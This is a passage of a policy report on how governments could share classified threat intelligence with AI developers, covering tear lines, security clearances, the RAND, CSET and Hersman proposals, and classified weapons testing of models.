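A public advisory can also increase demand for the secrets behind it. A developer that reads about Chinese companies using pools of accounts may want to know which accounts they are and whether any belong to its own customers. The advisory also eases Arrow's problem, because the developer can judge a sample of the agencies' work before giving anything in exchange for more.

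Mitch and colleagues at RAND describe an exchange that could use this effect. An intelligence agency writes a less secret version of a report about a phishing campaign against AI laboratories and sends it to them through a single liaison agency. The laboratories search their systems and report back, even if they find nothing. Those that found traces get further details, and the intelligence agencies learn how far the campaign has spread. A government could publish the less secret version and give the details only to members of a safety agreement, though the researchers did not propose limiting the exchange to members.

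The details are hard to use if the engineers aren't allowed to see them. The RAND researchers wrote that clearances allow deeper cooperation but limit who inside the company can read the material and require special secure rooms. For example, a cleared security chief might learn that hackers are hiding stolen data in traffic to one backup service. If the engineers who know how to search that traffic have no clearances, she can't tell them what to look for without revealing the secret.

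A tear line, the less secret version of a report, would let AI developers search for the threat it describes, but it would be just as useful to any outsider who obtained it. The secret version mainly adds background for the security chief.

Hersman suggests two partial remedies. Agencies could brief people once on a particular matter, or automatically lower a document's classification after a set time. The second would suit a membership agreement, because members could plan for when their engineers may read a warning. But if the document became unclassified, the agency would find it harder to explain why outsiders should still wait.

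### Three proposals for closer channels

In a blog post, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed light government measures without a new regulator or a membership condition. It argued that agencies can share threat intelligence and security practices now. It acknowledged that some intelligence would reveal too much about its source, but wrote that in those cases agencies could still teach companies what they have learned from running secure facilities. CSET also wrote that even creating the option to protect some model weights against state hackers could take years, because so many untrusted customers use the models.

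CSET also sees a use for classified data in testing models. Government laboratories can use it to check whether a model would help somebody build a chemical or biological weapon. The National Nuclear Security Administration already tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. A company can't easily buy this service, because no vendor may sell classified weapons data. This testing helps the developer avoid causing a disaster but doesn't protect its model weights.

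Mitch and colleagues expect sharing secret information to show executives which states are targeting them, help security teams judge how likely each method of attack is, and provide technical traces during an attack. They recommend asking developers what they need before building anything, because several earlier government platforms attracted few users or did not improve the information. They also warn that too much information can crowd out the few items that would stop an attack.

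The RAND report describes four ways to govern AI security. Three enforce common standards, either by law, as a condition of federal use, or through an industry body that certifies companies. The researchers discuss intelligence sharing mainly under the fourth, voluntary cooperation without required standards, which they rate low for the security it would achieve. They therefore treat secret warnings as help that developers receive without making a safety commitment in return. They also judge that, of the three enforced approaches, industry certification would give companies the weakest incentive to take part. A government could try to strengthen that incentive by reserving red teams and briefings for certified companies, but the researchers doubt the quality of government information, which suggests that the effect would be modest.

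Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center would go furthest. It would have cleared staff and secure computers, and officials and companies would analyze threats together. She wants it to start with biological weapons, because companies and agencies already have ways to share information about hacking. Developers would learn how real groups try to get and use dangerous materials, and could then train classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations, to recognize such attempts. In return, they would report suspicious behavior by their users, but not logs that identify those users. Officials could not use these reports to punish the companies.

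Weapons information of this kind would stay exclusive longer than anything in the five cases. No agency will publish it after ten months, and export control law can make it a crime for companies to share it with each other. But its value to a developer depends on how much the developer cares about misuse of its model, so it will not persuade a company to join a safety agreement if the company is staying out because it considers such risks exaggerated.

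Hersman suggests that, in addition to the secrets, protection from liability and from some export control penalties could draw companies to the center. This protection would be easier to withhold from outsiders than a warning, because nobody can leak it.

Meserole disagrees with the idea of a new institution. He told the House subcommittee in June 2026 that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective, and that officials should put meaningful information ahead of volume. This advice suits the Forum's six members, which already have those relationships, better than it suits laboratories outside the Forum. He also asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets companies share, which would help every developer, whether or not it joins a group.
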